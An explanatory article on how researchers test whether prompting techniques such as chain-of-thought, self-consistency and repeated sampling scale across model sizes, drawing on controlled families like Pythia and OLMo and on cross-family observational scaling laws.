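# Testing whether elicitation methods scale: controlled model families and observational scaling laws

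## Why a technique must be tested on many models

An elicitation method is a way to improve a language model's performance without retraining it. A user might reword the prompt, ask the same question several times, or add software that lets the model run code. Some of these methods have raised a model's test score by thirty points or more. To learn whether a method scales, researchers study how its benefit changes as models become more capable, and whether measurements on weak models can predict the benefit for strong ones.

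### Models, benchmarks and training compute

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a pretrained or "base" model that continues whatever text it receives. They then refine the base model in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists the main post-training methods as further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on tasks phrased as instructions, so it answers a question where a base model might add another question. Base models usually need a few solved examples in the prompt before they attempt a task properly, and supplying these examples is called few-shot prompting.

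A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is common in this literature. A model's score on it is the percentage of problems it gets right.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, has 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

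A compute scaling law relates this quantity to performance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write it for one family of models as

log E ≈ α + β log C

where E is the model's error and α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. If β is −0.1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by about 0.79, for small models and large ones alike. Benchmark accuracy cannot pass 100%, so for benchmark scores researchers often fit an S-shaped curve instead. Either way, the constants belong to one family and one way of using it. A different prompt may come with different constants.

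### Three techniques

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began the prompt with eight solved problems that included worked steps. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Under direct prompting, where the solved problems show only final answers, the model answered 27. With chain-of-thought prompting, it worked out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Many newer models don't need such a prompt because developers train them to produce a chain of thought by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these models reasoning systems.

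Self-consistency builds on chain-of-thought prompting. A model picks its words partly at random, so repeated runs on one problem give different chains of thought. Self-consistency takes the most common final answer. If five chains end in 18, 26, 18, 18 and 14, the answer is 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains per problem.

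A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a control loop so that the model can act as an agent. A coding scaffold, for example, lets the model open files, run tests, read error messages and try again. Many papers from 2026 say "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how practitioners still confuse the two words. Any score for an agent measures the model and scaffold together, and the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect this.

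### Trend or bend

Suppose a technique adds ten points to today's model. Will it add more to the successor, or less, or nothing?

The question arose with models of GPT-3's generation, when researchers found prompts that worked only on the largest models. Wei and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on four OpenAI models, which they believed had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. It changed their GSM8K scores by −1.7, −1.9, −1.6 and +31.3 points, respectively. They noticed that small models wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. Anyone with access to only the three smaller models would have dropped the idea. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls a technique "emergent" if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. It puts the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting on maths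 word problems at about 10²³ operations of training compute. It is just as reasonable to worry that a technique will help less as models get stronger, because they may already do unaided what it used to supply.

Testing a technique on one model cannot show whether it scales, and testing it on two is not much better. A hypothetical example uses three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. Each model's gain is its score with the technique minus its score without it.

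| | Model A | Model B | Model C, if the trend holds | Model C, if it bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the technique | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Score with the technique | 22 | 50 | 78 | 63 |
| Gain | 2 | 10 | 18 | 3 |

A researcher who has tested only Model B knows that the gain is 10 but not whether gains are rising or falling across models. Model A adds a second point, but a straight line fits any two points. Extending that line by one step predicts a gain of 18 for Model C, though the same two measurements are equally compatible with a gain of 3. The researcher needs a third model to see whether the gain keeps following the line, and several more to rule out that the third result was a fluke.

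Both patterns occur in real data, even with the same technique and the same models. Wang and colleagues measured how much self-consistency adds to chain-of-thought prompting on three Google models: UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). On GSM8K, the gain grew with model size, from 3.2 points to 10.6 to 17.9. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, it rose from 4.3 points to 23.9, then fell to 4.6. Extending a straight line through the first two MultiArith gains, plotted against the logarithm of parameter count, would have predicted a gain of about 38 points for PaLM, but PaLM already scored 94.7% without self-consistency and so could gain at most 5.3 points.

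### Floors, ceilings and noise

The MultiArith result shows a ceiling, where scores are so close to perfect that a real difference between models or techniques cannot show up. PaLM could gain at most 5.3 points, and it gained 4.6 with self-consistency. That is far fewer points than LaMDA gained, but self-consistency removed about 5% of the remaining errors for UL2, 50% for LaMDA and 87% for PaLM, so by that measure its benefit did not level off. A claim that a technique "stops helping" may therefore depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of remaining errors.

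A floor causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale. In one task that Wang and colleagues used, the model must join the last letters of four words. UL2 scored 0.0% with a single chain of thought and 0.0% with self-consistency, since a vote among 40 wrong answers yields a wrong answer. We can learn almost nothing from that result about how self-consistency would affect a model that can sometimes do the task. On yes-or-no questions, the floor is 50%, the score expected from guessing.

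Between floor and ceiling there is still chance to reckon with, and here it matters that the gain is a paired difference. The same model attempts the same n tasks twice, once with the technique and once without, and

gain = (1/n) × Σ (score with − score without)

with the sum running over the tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with an exam. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, perhaps last year's paper was easier. If both sat the same paper, the ten points mean more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra:

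Var(gain) = [Var(with) + Var(without) − 2 Cov(with, without)] / n

Pairing subtracts the covariance, which is positive when tasks that are easy under one condition tend to be easy under the other. Miller derives the formula for two models, but it also holds for one model under two prompts.

The benefit of pairing depends on the benchmark. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models with around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual 5% significance test without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

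Scaling studies then subtract a second time to compare the gain on one model with the gain on another. If each gain has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 5.7 points. With errors that large, the rise from 10 to 18 in the toy table could not be distinguished from chance.

Pairing also requires that nothing else change. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, and later scored 95%. The later score followed repairs to the grading and the tasks, as well as a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. The scaffold accounts for some of the 53-point gain, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much.

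The "without" condition needs to be specified just as carefully. Self-consistency raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 17.9 points over a single chain of thought, but the gain over direct prompting would be more than 56 points.

### Two ways to get many models

One design uses a controlled family, a set of models trained by the same recipe that differ mainly in size or amount of training. OLMo and Pythia are examples. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order. If a technique's gain rises from the smallest model to the largest, size is the obvious explanation, because little else changed. But most families contain few models. Ruan and colleagues put the usual number at three to five, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers often test PaLM at just 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In the experiments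 of Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought gains on GSM8K at those three sizes were −0.8, 20.3 and 39.0 points. The benefit evidently begins somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, but three models are too few to show where or how abruptly.

The other design pools existing models. Ruan and colleagues gathered 77 base models from 21 families, enough to show the shape of a curve. These models differ in more than capability. Some were trained mostly on code, some on artificial text, and some developers were much better than others at turning compute into performance. Parameter counts are not comparable across families either. Chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's GSM8K score by 2.5 points at 68 billion parameters, while it raised PaLM's by 20.3 at 62 billion. Cross-family studies therefore place models on a common capability scale, inferred from their benchmark scores, but models with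 similar capability scores can still differ in other ways. A family trained on a lot of code may score well and also respond well to chain-of-thought prompting, and a fit across families could then attribute an effect of the code to general capability.

### Predicting a score and predicting a gain

A curve that predicts scores well can still predict gains badly. Ruan and colleagues fit one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it, and take the gap between them as the predicted gain. If the curves predict 70 and 75 for a new model that actually scores 67 and 78, each prediction is off by only 3 points, but the predicted gain is 5 and the true gain is 11. Conversely, if both curves are ten points too high, the predicted gain is still exactly right.

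Scores on a benchmark such as GSM8K range from near zero to near perfect across models, and capability accounts for most of that range, so even a crude curve can appear to fit them well. The gain is usually much smaller than that range. Curves with an average error of a few points on scores therefore predict the gain well only if the gain is a good deal larger than the error, or if the two curves tend to err in the same direction.

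Where the new model falls relative to the old ones also matters. Interpolation means predicting results for a model that falls between models already in the fit, and a smooth curve with enough points is usually adequate for this. Extrapolation means predicting results for a model beyond all of them, as forecasts about next year's models require. To test extrapolation, researchers fit the curve to the weaker models and check its predictions on the strongest ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted theirs to 47 models with no more training compute than Meta's Llama-2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and checked the predictions on 30 held-out models that used more.

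That is an extrapolation in compute, but less of one in time, because the held-out models already existed and some were larger models from the same families as those in the fit. A model released two years later may be unlike anything in the fit, for instance because its developers trained it to reason step by step without a prompt. The curve would then have to hold for a new kind of model as well as a stronger one.

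## Controlled model families such as Pythia and OLMo

Few academic groups can afford to train their own controlled family, so most use a published one. Pythia comes from EleutherAI, an open research group, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Both groups published their training data and their intermediate and finished models, so outsiders can check how similar the models in each family are.

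### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia's eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of English writing. They gave every model the text in the same order. During each run they saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the model's parameters. Ten come from the first 512 training steps, and the other 144 are spread evenly over the run.

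At any given step, all eight models have trained on exactly the same text. If a prompt helps the larger ones more at that step, the reason cannot be that they have trained on more maths problems, or on the same problems more recently. Researchers can also hold size fixed and vary the training by comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues used both comparisons to test whether models do better on tasks whose key terms appear often in the training text. The link emerged only after 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training, and was largely absent from models below 2.8 billion parameters. The finished models alone could have shown the difference between sizes, but finding when the link emerged required the earlier checkpoints.

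Public training data also lets researchers change the data and measure the effect. The Pythia team retrained models on data with mostly feminine pronouns for the last 7% or 21% of training, and the models' measured gender bias fell. A similar experiment could test whether code in the training data makes a model respond better to chain-of-thought prompting. If the developer kept the data secret, researchers would have to guess what they were changing.

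A few other things still change with size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is about eight times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers while the 410-million one has 24, so larger models don't always have more layers. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the number of training tokens per parameter falls from roughly 4,300 for the smallest model to about 25 for the largest.

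A technique's gain per tenfold increase in model size depends on whether the parameter count includes embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters in total but only 19 million without embeddings. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total count, and 600 times without embeddings. The Pythia team recommends leaving embeddings out.

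The original suite also has only one run per size on each dataset. Training involves random choices, such as the parameters' starting values, so a second run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. The suite does have a second copy, but it was trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, so the data changed too. Later multi-seed Pythia runs repeat the training from different random starts, so researchers can check whether a difference between two sizes is bigger than the difference between two runs of one size.

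### OLMo

Ai2 began the OLMo line in 2024. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first model together with its training data, code, logs and checkpoints. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert, that release included four 7-billion-parameter models that shared their starting parameters but differed in hardware, amount of text and the way training ended. Three later releases are most useful for studying scale. (Ai2 dropped the inner capitals with the third generation.)

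| Release | Sizes (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, from November 2024 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Up to 5 trillion for 7B and 13B, up to 6 trillion for 32B | Base, Instruct |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion | Base, Instruct, Think, RL-Zero (7B only) |
| Olmicro, November 2026 | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion, rising with size | Base |

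Ai2 keeps the training recipe roughly constant across model sizes within a generation. The *OLMo 2* page describes the 32-billion-parameter model as a scaled-up version of the recipe for the two middle sizes. But developers feel some pressure to depart from a shared recipe. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, Nathan Lambert recalls that the team held back the 1-billion-parameter model because its scores looked mediocre and they thought such a small model needed special settings. Tuning the recipe for one size improves that model but makes it harder to isolate the effect of scale, because the recipe then changes along with the size.

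Olmo 3 offers a comparison that Pythia lacks, between three ways of post-training the same base model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Olmo 3 Think learns to write out extended reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct learns to answer without it. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no worked examples first. All three exist at 7 billion parameters, so a researcher could measure the gain from a prompt on each and attribute any difference to post-training, since size and pretraining are identical. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly follows OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters through each stage of post-training to see how a model's use of its internal representations changes.

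Ettinger and colleagues give one reason for RL-Zero that bears directly on elicitation. In earlier work they cite, fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. They also note that even meaningless rewards can seem to work if test questions have leaked into the pretraining data. Open data lets researchers look for such leaks, and the Olmo team removed overlaps between the RL-Zero training problems and the earlier training data.

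Olmo 3's developers put instructions and written-out reasoning into the middle stage of the base model's training to prepare it for post-training. Because the base model was trained on examples of reasoning, its gain from chain-of-thought prompting may not be comparable with that of a base model from 2022.

Almost everything changes between OLMo generations, including the data, training stages and reasoning behavior. Plotting two generations together by parameter count would mix these changes with the effect of size. For example, OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, a December 2025 update, both have 32 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the older model scores 49.2% and the newer one 96.2%. On PopQA, which tests factual recall, the score falls from 37.2% to 30.9%.

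Since then Ai2 has also changed the architecture. In March 2026 it released a hybrid model in base and post-trained stages (Ai2, 2026), and Olmicro builds on the same design. Standard language models use attention layers, which can use information from every earlier token directly. In Olmicro, 80% of the layers are instead recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of earlier tokens.

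Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the Olmicro suite, which includes 1,707 checkpoints, as a successor to Pythia. Unlike in Pythia, larger models were trained on more text. The largest Olmicro has about 10 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on about 12 times as much text, so its pretraining used nearly 120 times the compute. This resembles how developers scale models, but researchers have to use the checkpoints to separate the effects of model size from those of data.

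Ai2 also tested whether the family's scores are predictable. A line through the results of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. That average rises from 27.4 to 56.5 across the family. The gain from a prompt might not follow a line, even though the scores do.

### Chain-of-thought prompting at twelve sizes

The best-known test of an elicitation method on families of models is older than Pythia. In 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the same eight worked examples to five sizes of LaMDA, four of GPT-3 and three of PaLM. These are the GSM8K scores with that prompt and with direct prompting, in per cent:

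| Family | Parameters | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
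| | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

They concluded that the technique helps only models of around 100 billion parameters, but in their own table PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion, which weakens that claim. In all three families, the technique slightly hurts performance up to 8 billion parameters and clearly helps at the largest size.

Scores fell for all the small models, but these models solved so few problems that we can't tell whether the harm was already shrinking as the models grew. Of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the smallest LaMDA model went from about 34 correct answers to about 5, which is probably a real loss. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model went from about 65 to about 54, which could easily be chance.

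The threshold also depends on the task. On the easier MultiArith problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model from 4.2% to 15.8%. The gain grew to 66.4 points at 62 billion parameters, then fell to 52.5 at 540 billion, where PaLM approached the maximum score. A researcher who had studied only MultiArith would have concluded that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at or below 8 billion parameters.

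The prompt's wording also affects the measured gain. On LaMDA 137B, Wei and colleagues tried worked examples written by other people, a terser style and examples from GSM8K's training problems. Scores ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%, or 4.6 to 11.1 points above direct prompting. That 6.5-point spread is wider than the 5.3-point difference between LaMDA's gains at 68 and 137 billion parameters. For the comparison across sizes, they kept the wording constant by using one prompt. But another prompt might have given a differently shaped curve, and they tested alternative prompts at only one size.

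The three families were not equally controlled. The GPT-3 models had already been instruction-tuned, and OpenAI's names for them suggest that the largest belonged to a later version than the other three. Some of its 31-point gain may come from whatever changed between versions. Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in code, gained 43.4 points, more than PaLM at 540 billion parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed Codex's size, but the result is a reason to suspect that training on code affects how much a model benefits.

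The threshold of 100 billion parameters for chain-of-thought prompting is outdated because newer small models are trained on far more text. GPT-3's largest model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens with over twice the compute. The curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted to open models imply that chain-of-thought adds about 10 points on GSM8K at the training compute of Llama-2 7B. The same fits imply that it begins to help even earlier in Microsoft's Phi models, which have 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and were trained largely on artificial text. These are estimates from fitted curves rather than measurements on single models, but they are hard to reconcile with a threshold near 100 billion.

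Wei and colleagues also had a Python program redo the arithmetic in each finished chain of thought. On SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, this correction helped stronger models less, adding 15.8 points for UL2 (20 billion parameters), 4.6 for LaMDA 137B and 0.8 for PaLM 540B. PaLM got 21% of the problems wrong before the correction, so a ceiling does not explain its small gain. More likely, its errors were no longer arithmetic slips. On GSM8K, where understanding the question is harder, the correction added 1.7 to 3.5 points for every model they tried. These models come from different families, so the comparison is only suggestive.

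### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling gives a model several attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. Without such tests, the user still has to choose among the attempts, for example by majority vote, as in self-consistency.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, studied this on a controlled family of their own at Apple. It comprised 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. If Q is the share of problems that a model solves within k attempts, and C is its training compute, their equation is

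log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

where A, α, β and δ are constants that they fit to the data. The quantity −log Q measures failure and reaches zero when the model solves everything. For a fixed model, each doubling of k shrinks it by a constant proportion, and the size of that proportion depends on β + δ log C. If δ were zero, extra attempts would help weak and strong models equally by this measure. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the researchers found that extra attempts helped more as training compute increased.

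A stronger effect on this scale can still mean a smaller gain in points. For example, if three hypothetical models solve 5%, 50% and 90% of problems on the first attempt, and 32 attempts divide −log Q by 2, 4 and 8 respectively, the models then solve about 22%, 84% and 99%. The gains are 17, 34 and 9 points, so the technique appears to help the strongest model least, even though it cut that model's failures by the largest factor.

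To test the equation, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs with less than 6 × 10²¹ operations and at most 32 attempts. Its predictions for the data they left out were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Because the equation covers both single and multiple attempts, it also predicts the gain without separately fitted curves. However, the 2.8-point error is for the success rates and does not show how far off the predicted gains were.

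### Adding "Wait," on OLMo 2 checkpoints

Checkpoints also let researchers test whether a prompt becomes more useful as a model trains. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) did this with 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The company's researchers suspected that models begin learning to notice their own mistakes during pretraining, although many researchers had credited reinforcement learning with teaching this ability.

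They started from correct chains of thought and used other models to insert small errors that led to a wrong answer. They then gave each checkpoint a question and the faulty reasoning, followed by the word "Wait," and had it continue. The questions came from six datasets covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 across the datasets and averaged 0.76. The researchers also ran the planted-error tests on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and accuracy again rose with model size.

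These correlations concern the score after "Wait,", which would rise with training even if the word did nothing. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared three conditions on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. In one the faulty reasoning had no ending added, in another it ended in "Wait,", and in the last it ended in "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two, and they found that it follows a simple mixture:

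accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy when told of the mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no ending, counting only answers that do not mention an error)

Here e is the share of answers in which the model openly says that something is wrong. If models rarely mention an error without a nudge, subtracting the accuracy with no ending leaves approximately

gain ≈ e × (accuracy when told of the mistake − accuracy with no ending)

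The gain from "Wait," is therefore how often it gets the model to admit the error, multiplied by how much admitting the error helps. On this dataset, the correlation between e and log compute was 0.85, so the gain rose with training unless the gap in brackets shrank enough to offset the increase in e. The researchers did find a significant benefit from the trigger. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to explaining why a gain grows, because it splits the gain into parts that can be measured separately.

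Planting an error creates a handicap that ordinary prompting does not have, so a large gain here need not mean that "Wait," improves answers to ordinary questions. The 40 checkpoints also come from training runs at only three sizes, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run have nearly the same parameters, so a correlation across them is weaker evidence than the same correlation across 40 independent models.

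When the models had to correct their own errors, the trend was much weaker. Correlations between accuracy and log compute ranged from 0.09 on trivia questions to 0.69 on one of the coding tasks. This is partly because the researchers kept the questions the same throughout by using only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, which left a small set of the hardest questions. The 32-billion-parameter model had only 50 from the cleaned-up GSM8K, so each answer changed accuracy by two percentage points. Explicit admissions of error still rose with compute on all six datasets, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88, so models apparently learn to say that something is wrong before they can reliably correct it.

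### Floors and short ladders

Pythia's controlled design doesn't help when a test is too hard for all of its models. MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. In the data that Ruan and colleagues compiled, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile scores 25.6% and the 70-million one 25.3%. Yet the two differ widely in ability. On HellaSwag, where models pick a sensible ending for a short passage, they score 70.3% and 27.2%. If chain-of-thought prompting produced no gain on MMLU at any Pythia size, the most likely explanation would be that none of the models could do the exam with or without it.

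Models that write out their answers can score below chance, which can make losses misleading. AQuA is a set of algebra questions with five options, so a model that reasons badly and then guesses should still score about 20%. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest LaMDA model's score on AQuA from 23.5% to 8.3%, so many of its chains of thought probably ended without a usable answer. The 15-point loss may therefore reflect a failure to follow the format more than damage to the model's reasoning.

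Newer suites reduce the problem. According to Ai2, even the smallest Olmicro model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they used small models to plan Olmo 3. They pooled related tasks, added questions to noisy tests and dropped some tests. They also used substitute measures that still show progress when accuracy is at chance. A common one is the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. As Krajewski and colleagues point out, this measure has no obvious equivalent when the model has to produce its own answer, and chain-of-thought prompting always requires that.

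The other weakness is the small number of sizes. OLMo 2 has four and Olmo 3 only two. Checkpoints can fill some of the gaps, but a model halfway through training differs from a finished model trained on half as much text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

Ruan and colleagues checked how well a single family can predict its own larger members from training compute. They found that accurate extrapolation typically takes at least five models, though having that many did not guarantee it. They tested Qwen1.5, an earlier Alibaba family, on two tasks without arithmetic and Meta's OPT on two arithmetic tasks. Each family extrapolated well on one of its tasks and badly on the other, even though both are fairly large, with seven sizes of Qwen1.5 and eight of OPT in the researchers' collection. Qwen1.5 is also less controlled than it looks, because its models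 were trained on different amounts of data: 2.4 trillion tokens for sizes up to 4 billion parameters, 4 trillion for those from 7 to 32 billion, and 3 trillion for the 72-billion-parameter model.

More models do not remove the problem entirely. Krajewski and colleagues had models trained at dozens of budgets with one recipe, and their predictions for larger models still missed by 2 points on average over twelve benchmarks. Their largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Ai2's error of 0.3 points on Olmicro was for an average over many tasks, in which errors on individual tasks can cancel out. An elicitation study usually needs two forecasts for a single task. If these missed by 5.6 points in opposite directions, the predicted gain would be off by about 11 points, which is as large as the whole chain-of-thought gain implied for a model like Llama-2 7B.

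## Putting models from different families on one capability scale

Pooling models from many developers makes up for the shortage of sizes within one family, but parameter counts and training compute are not comparable across families. Ruan and colleagues therefore build the horizontal axis from benchmark scores, which researchers can measure even for models whose developers disclose nothing about training.

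### From eight benchmarks to three capability scores

The researchers start with a table of their 77 base models, with a column for each of eight benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, GSM8K maths and HumanEval programming. ARC-C contains grade-school science questions, while HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and XWinograd consists of pronoun puzzles in several languages. Scores depend on the prompt, so they took most of them from public leaderboards with fixed procedures and ran the rest of the evaluations with standard tools. Instruction-tuned models have a separate table and scale.

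Less than 1% of the table's entries are missing, including the HumanEval scores for the four Falcon models. The procedure first uses the benchmark's average as an estimate for each missing score. It then runs the analysis described below on the completed table, replaces each estimate with the value implied by the model's other scores, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A strong model therefore gets a high estimate rather than an average one.

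The analysis is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with a few new columns that keep as much of the variation as possible. With two benchmarks, we could plot each model's MMLU score against its HellaSwag score. Strong models tend to do well on both, so the points would form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's score on it is how far along that direction the model lies. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first. With eight benchmarks the arithmetic is the same, but there are up to eight components, each capturing as much of the remaining spread as possible.

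Ruan and colleagues keep three. In symbols,

S = γB

where B is the list of a model's eight benchmark scores (after subtracting each benchmark's average), γ is a grid of 3 × 8 weights and S is the model's three capability scores. Each capability score is thus a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The first accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models and is roughly an overall average. The second gives most weight to maths and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Together they cover about 97%.

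The three numbers leave 3% of the variance unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error is about 17% of the typical spread in scores (√0.03 ≈ 0.17). If models' scores typically vary by 18 points around the average, scores reconstructed from the three numbers will typically be off by about 3 points. That is accurate enough to rank most models, but the error is at least as large as the gain from some elicitation methods.

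### Fitting a task and converting to compute

To predict performance on a new task, such as two-digit multiplication, the researchers fit

E ≈ h · σ(βᵀS + α)

E is a model's error rate on the task, from 0 to 1, and S is again its three capability scores. β is a set of three weights, so βᵀS means β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃. The constant α shifts the curve left or right. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which gives the curve its S shape. The highest error rate the curve allows is h, so 1 − h is the lowest accuracy, such as the accuracy from guessing. The researchers restrict h to between 0.8 and 1, and in most of their fits it is 1. They choose β, α and h by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

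When h is 1, the log-odds of a model's accuracy p, log(p/(1 − p)), are a linear function of its capability scores. Ruan and colleagues fit accuracy instead of error in their plots and published equations, which only flips the signs of β and α. They also leave GSM8K out of the benchmark table when predicting GSM8K or simple arithmetic, because otherwise they would be predicting maths scores largely from maths scores.

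The weighted sum P = βᵀS + α is all that a prediction needs, but a value of −2.2 means little to a reader. The researchers therefore convert it to compute. Within one family, they expect P to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, so that P = w log C + b. They estimate w and b on the Llama-2 models and then solve for the compute (their equation 8):

log C̄ = (βᵀS + α − b) / w

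C̄ is the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, the training compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it on this task. For two-digit multiplication, the published constants are w = 2.22 and b = −4.45, with logarithms to base 10 and compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The benchmark scores of Meta's OPT 66B give P = −2.18. Then log C̄ = (−2.18 + 4.45)/2.22 = 1.02, so C̄ is about 11 × 10²¹ operations. Meta used about 71 × 10²¹ operations to train the model.

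The published equations give these values for OPT 66B and three other models, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations:

| Model | Actual training compute | Predicted accuracy, two-digit multiplication | Equivalent compute, two-digit multiplication | Equivalent compute, three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 71 | 10% | 11 | 5 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 1.2 | 35% | 54 | 18 |
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 43% | 76 | 74 |
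| CodeLlama 7B | 106 | 60% | 160 | 420 |

Llama-2 7B's estimated compute is close to its actual compute, as it should be. On multiplication, Phi-1.5 appears to have used its compute about 45 times as efficiently as a Llama-2 model. This overstates its efficiency, because its training compute figure excludes the compute other models used to generate its synthetic training text.

Equivalent compute also depends on the task. CodeLlama 7B has an equivalent compute of 160 units for multiplication and 420 for subtraction, because the two fits weight the capability scores differently. The same model can therefore appear at different points on two graphs whose horizontal axes are both labeled "Llama-2-equivalent compute". The conversion uses only three Llama-2 sizes, but this small number can't make the predictions worse, because the conversion relabels the axis without moving any model relative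 to the curve.

### How well the scale predicts

The conversion to compute assumes that, within a family, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues found that a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first capability score (R² above 0.9) in each family they plotted that had a consistent recipe. The pattern held for the multilingual BLOOM models and for StarCoder, which was trained on code. The high R² is limited evidence of a linear relationship, because many families have only three or four sizes, and almost any steadily rising quantity lies close to a line through three points. The second and third scores followed compute less closely.

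In the harder test, the researchers held out 30 models and predicted their results from the 47 that used no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations). They filled gaps in the data and computed the principal components using only those 47, so no information from the stronger models could leak into the scale. Llama-3 70B, the held-out model that used the most compute, used 75 times as much as the cutoff.

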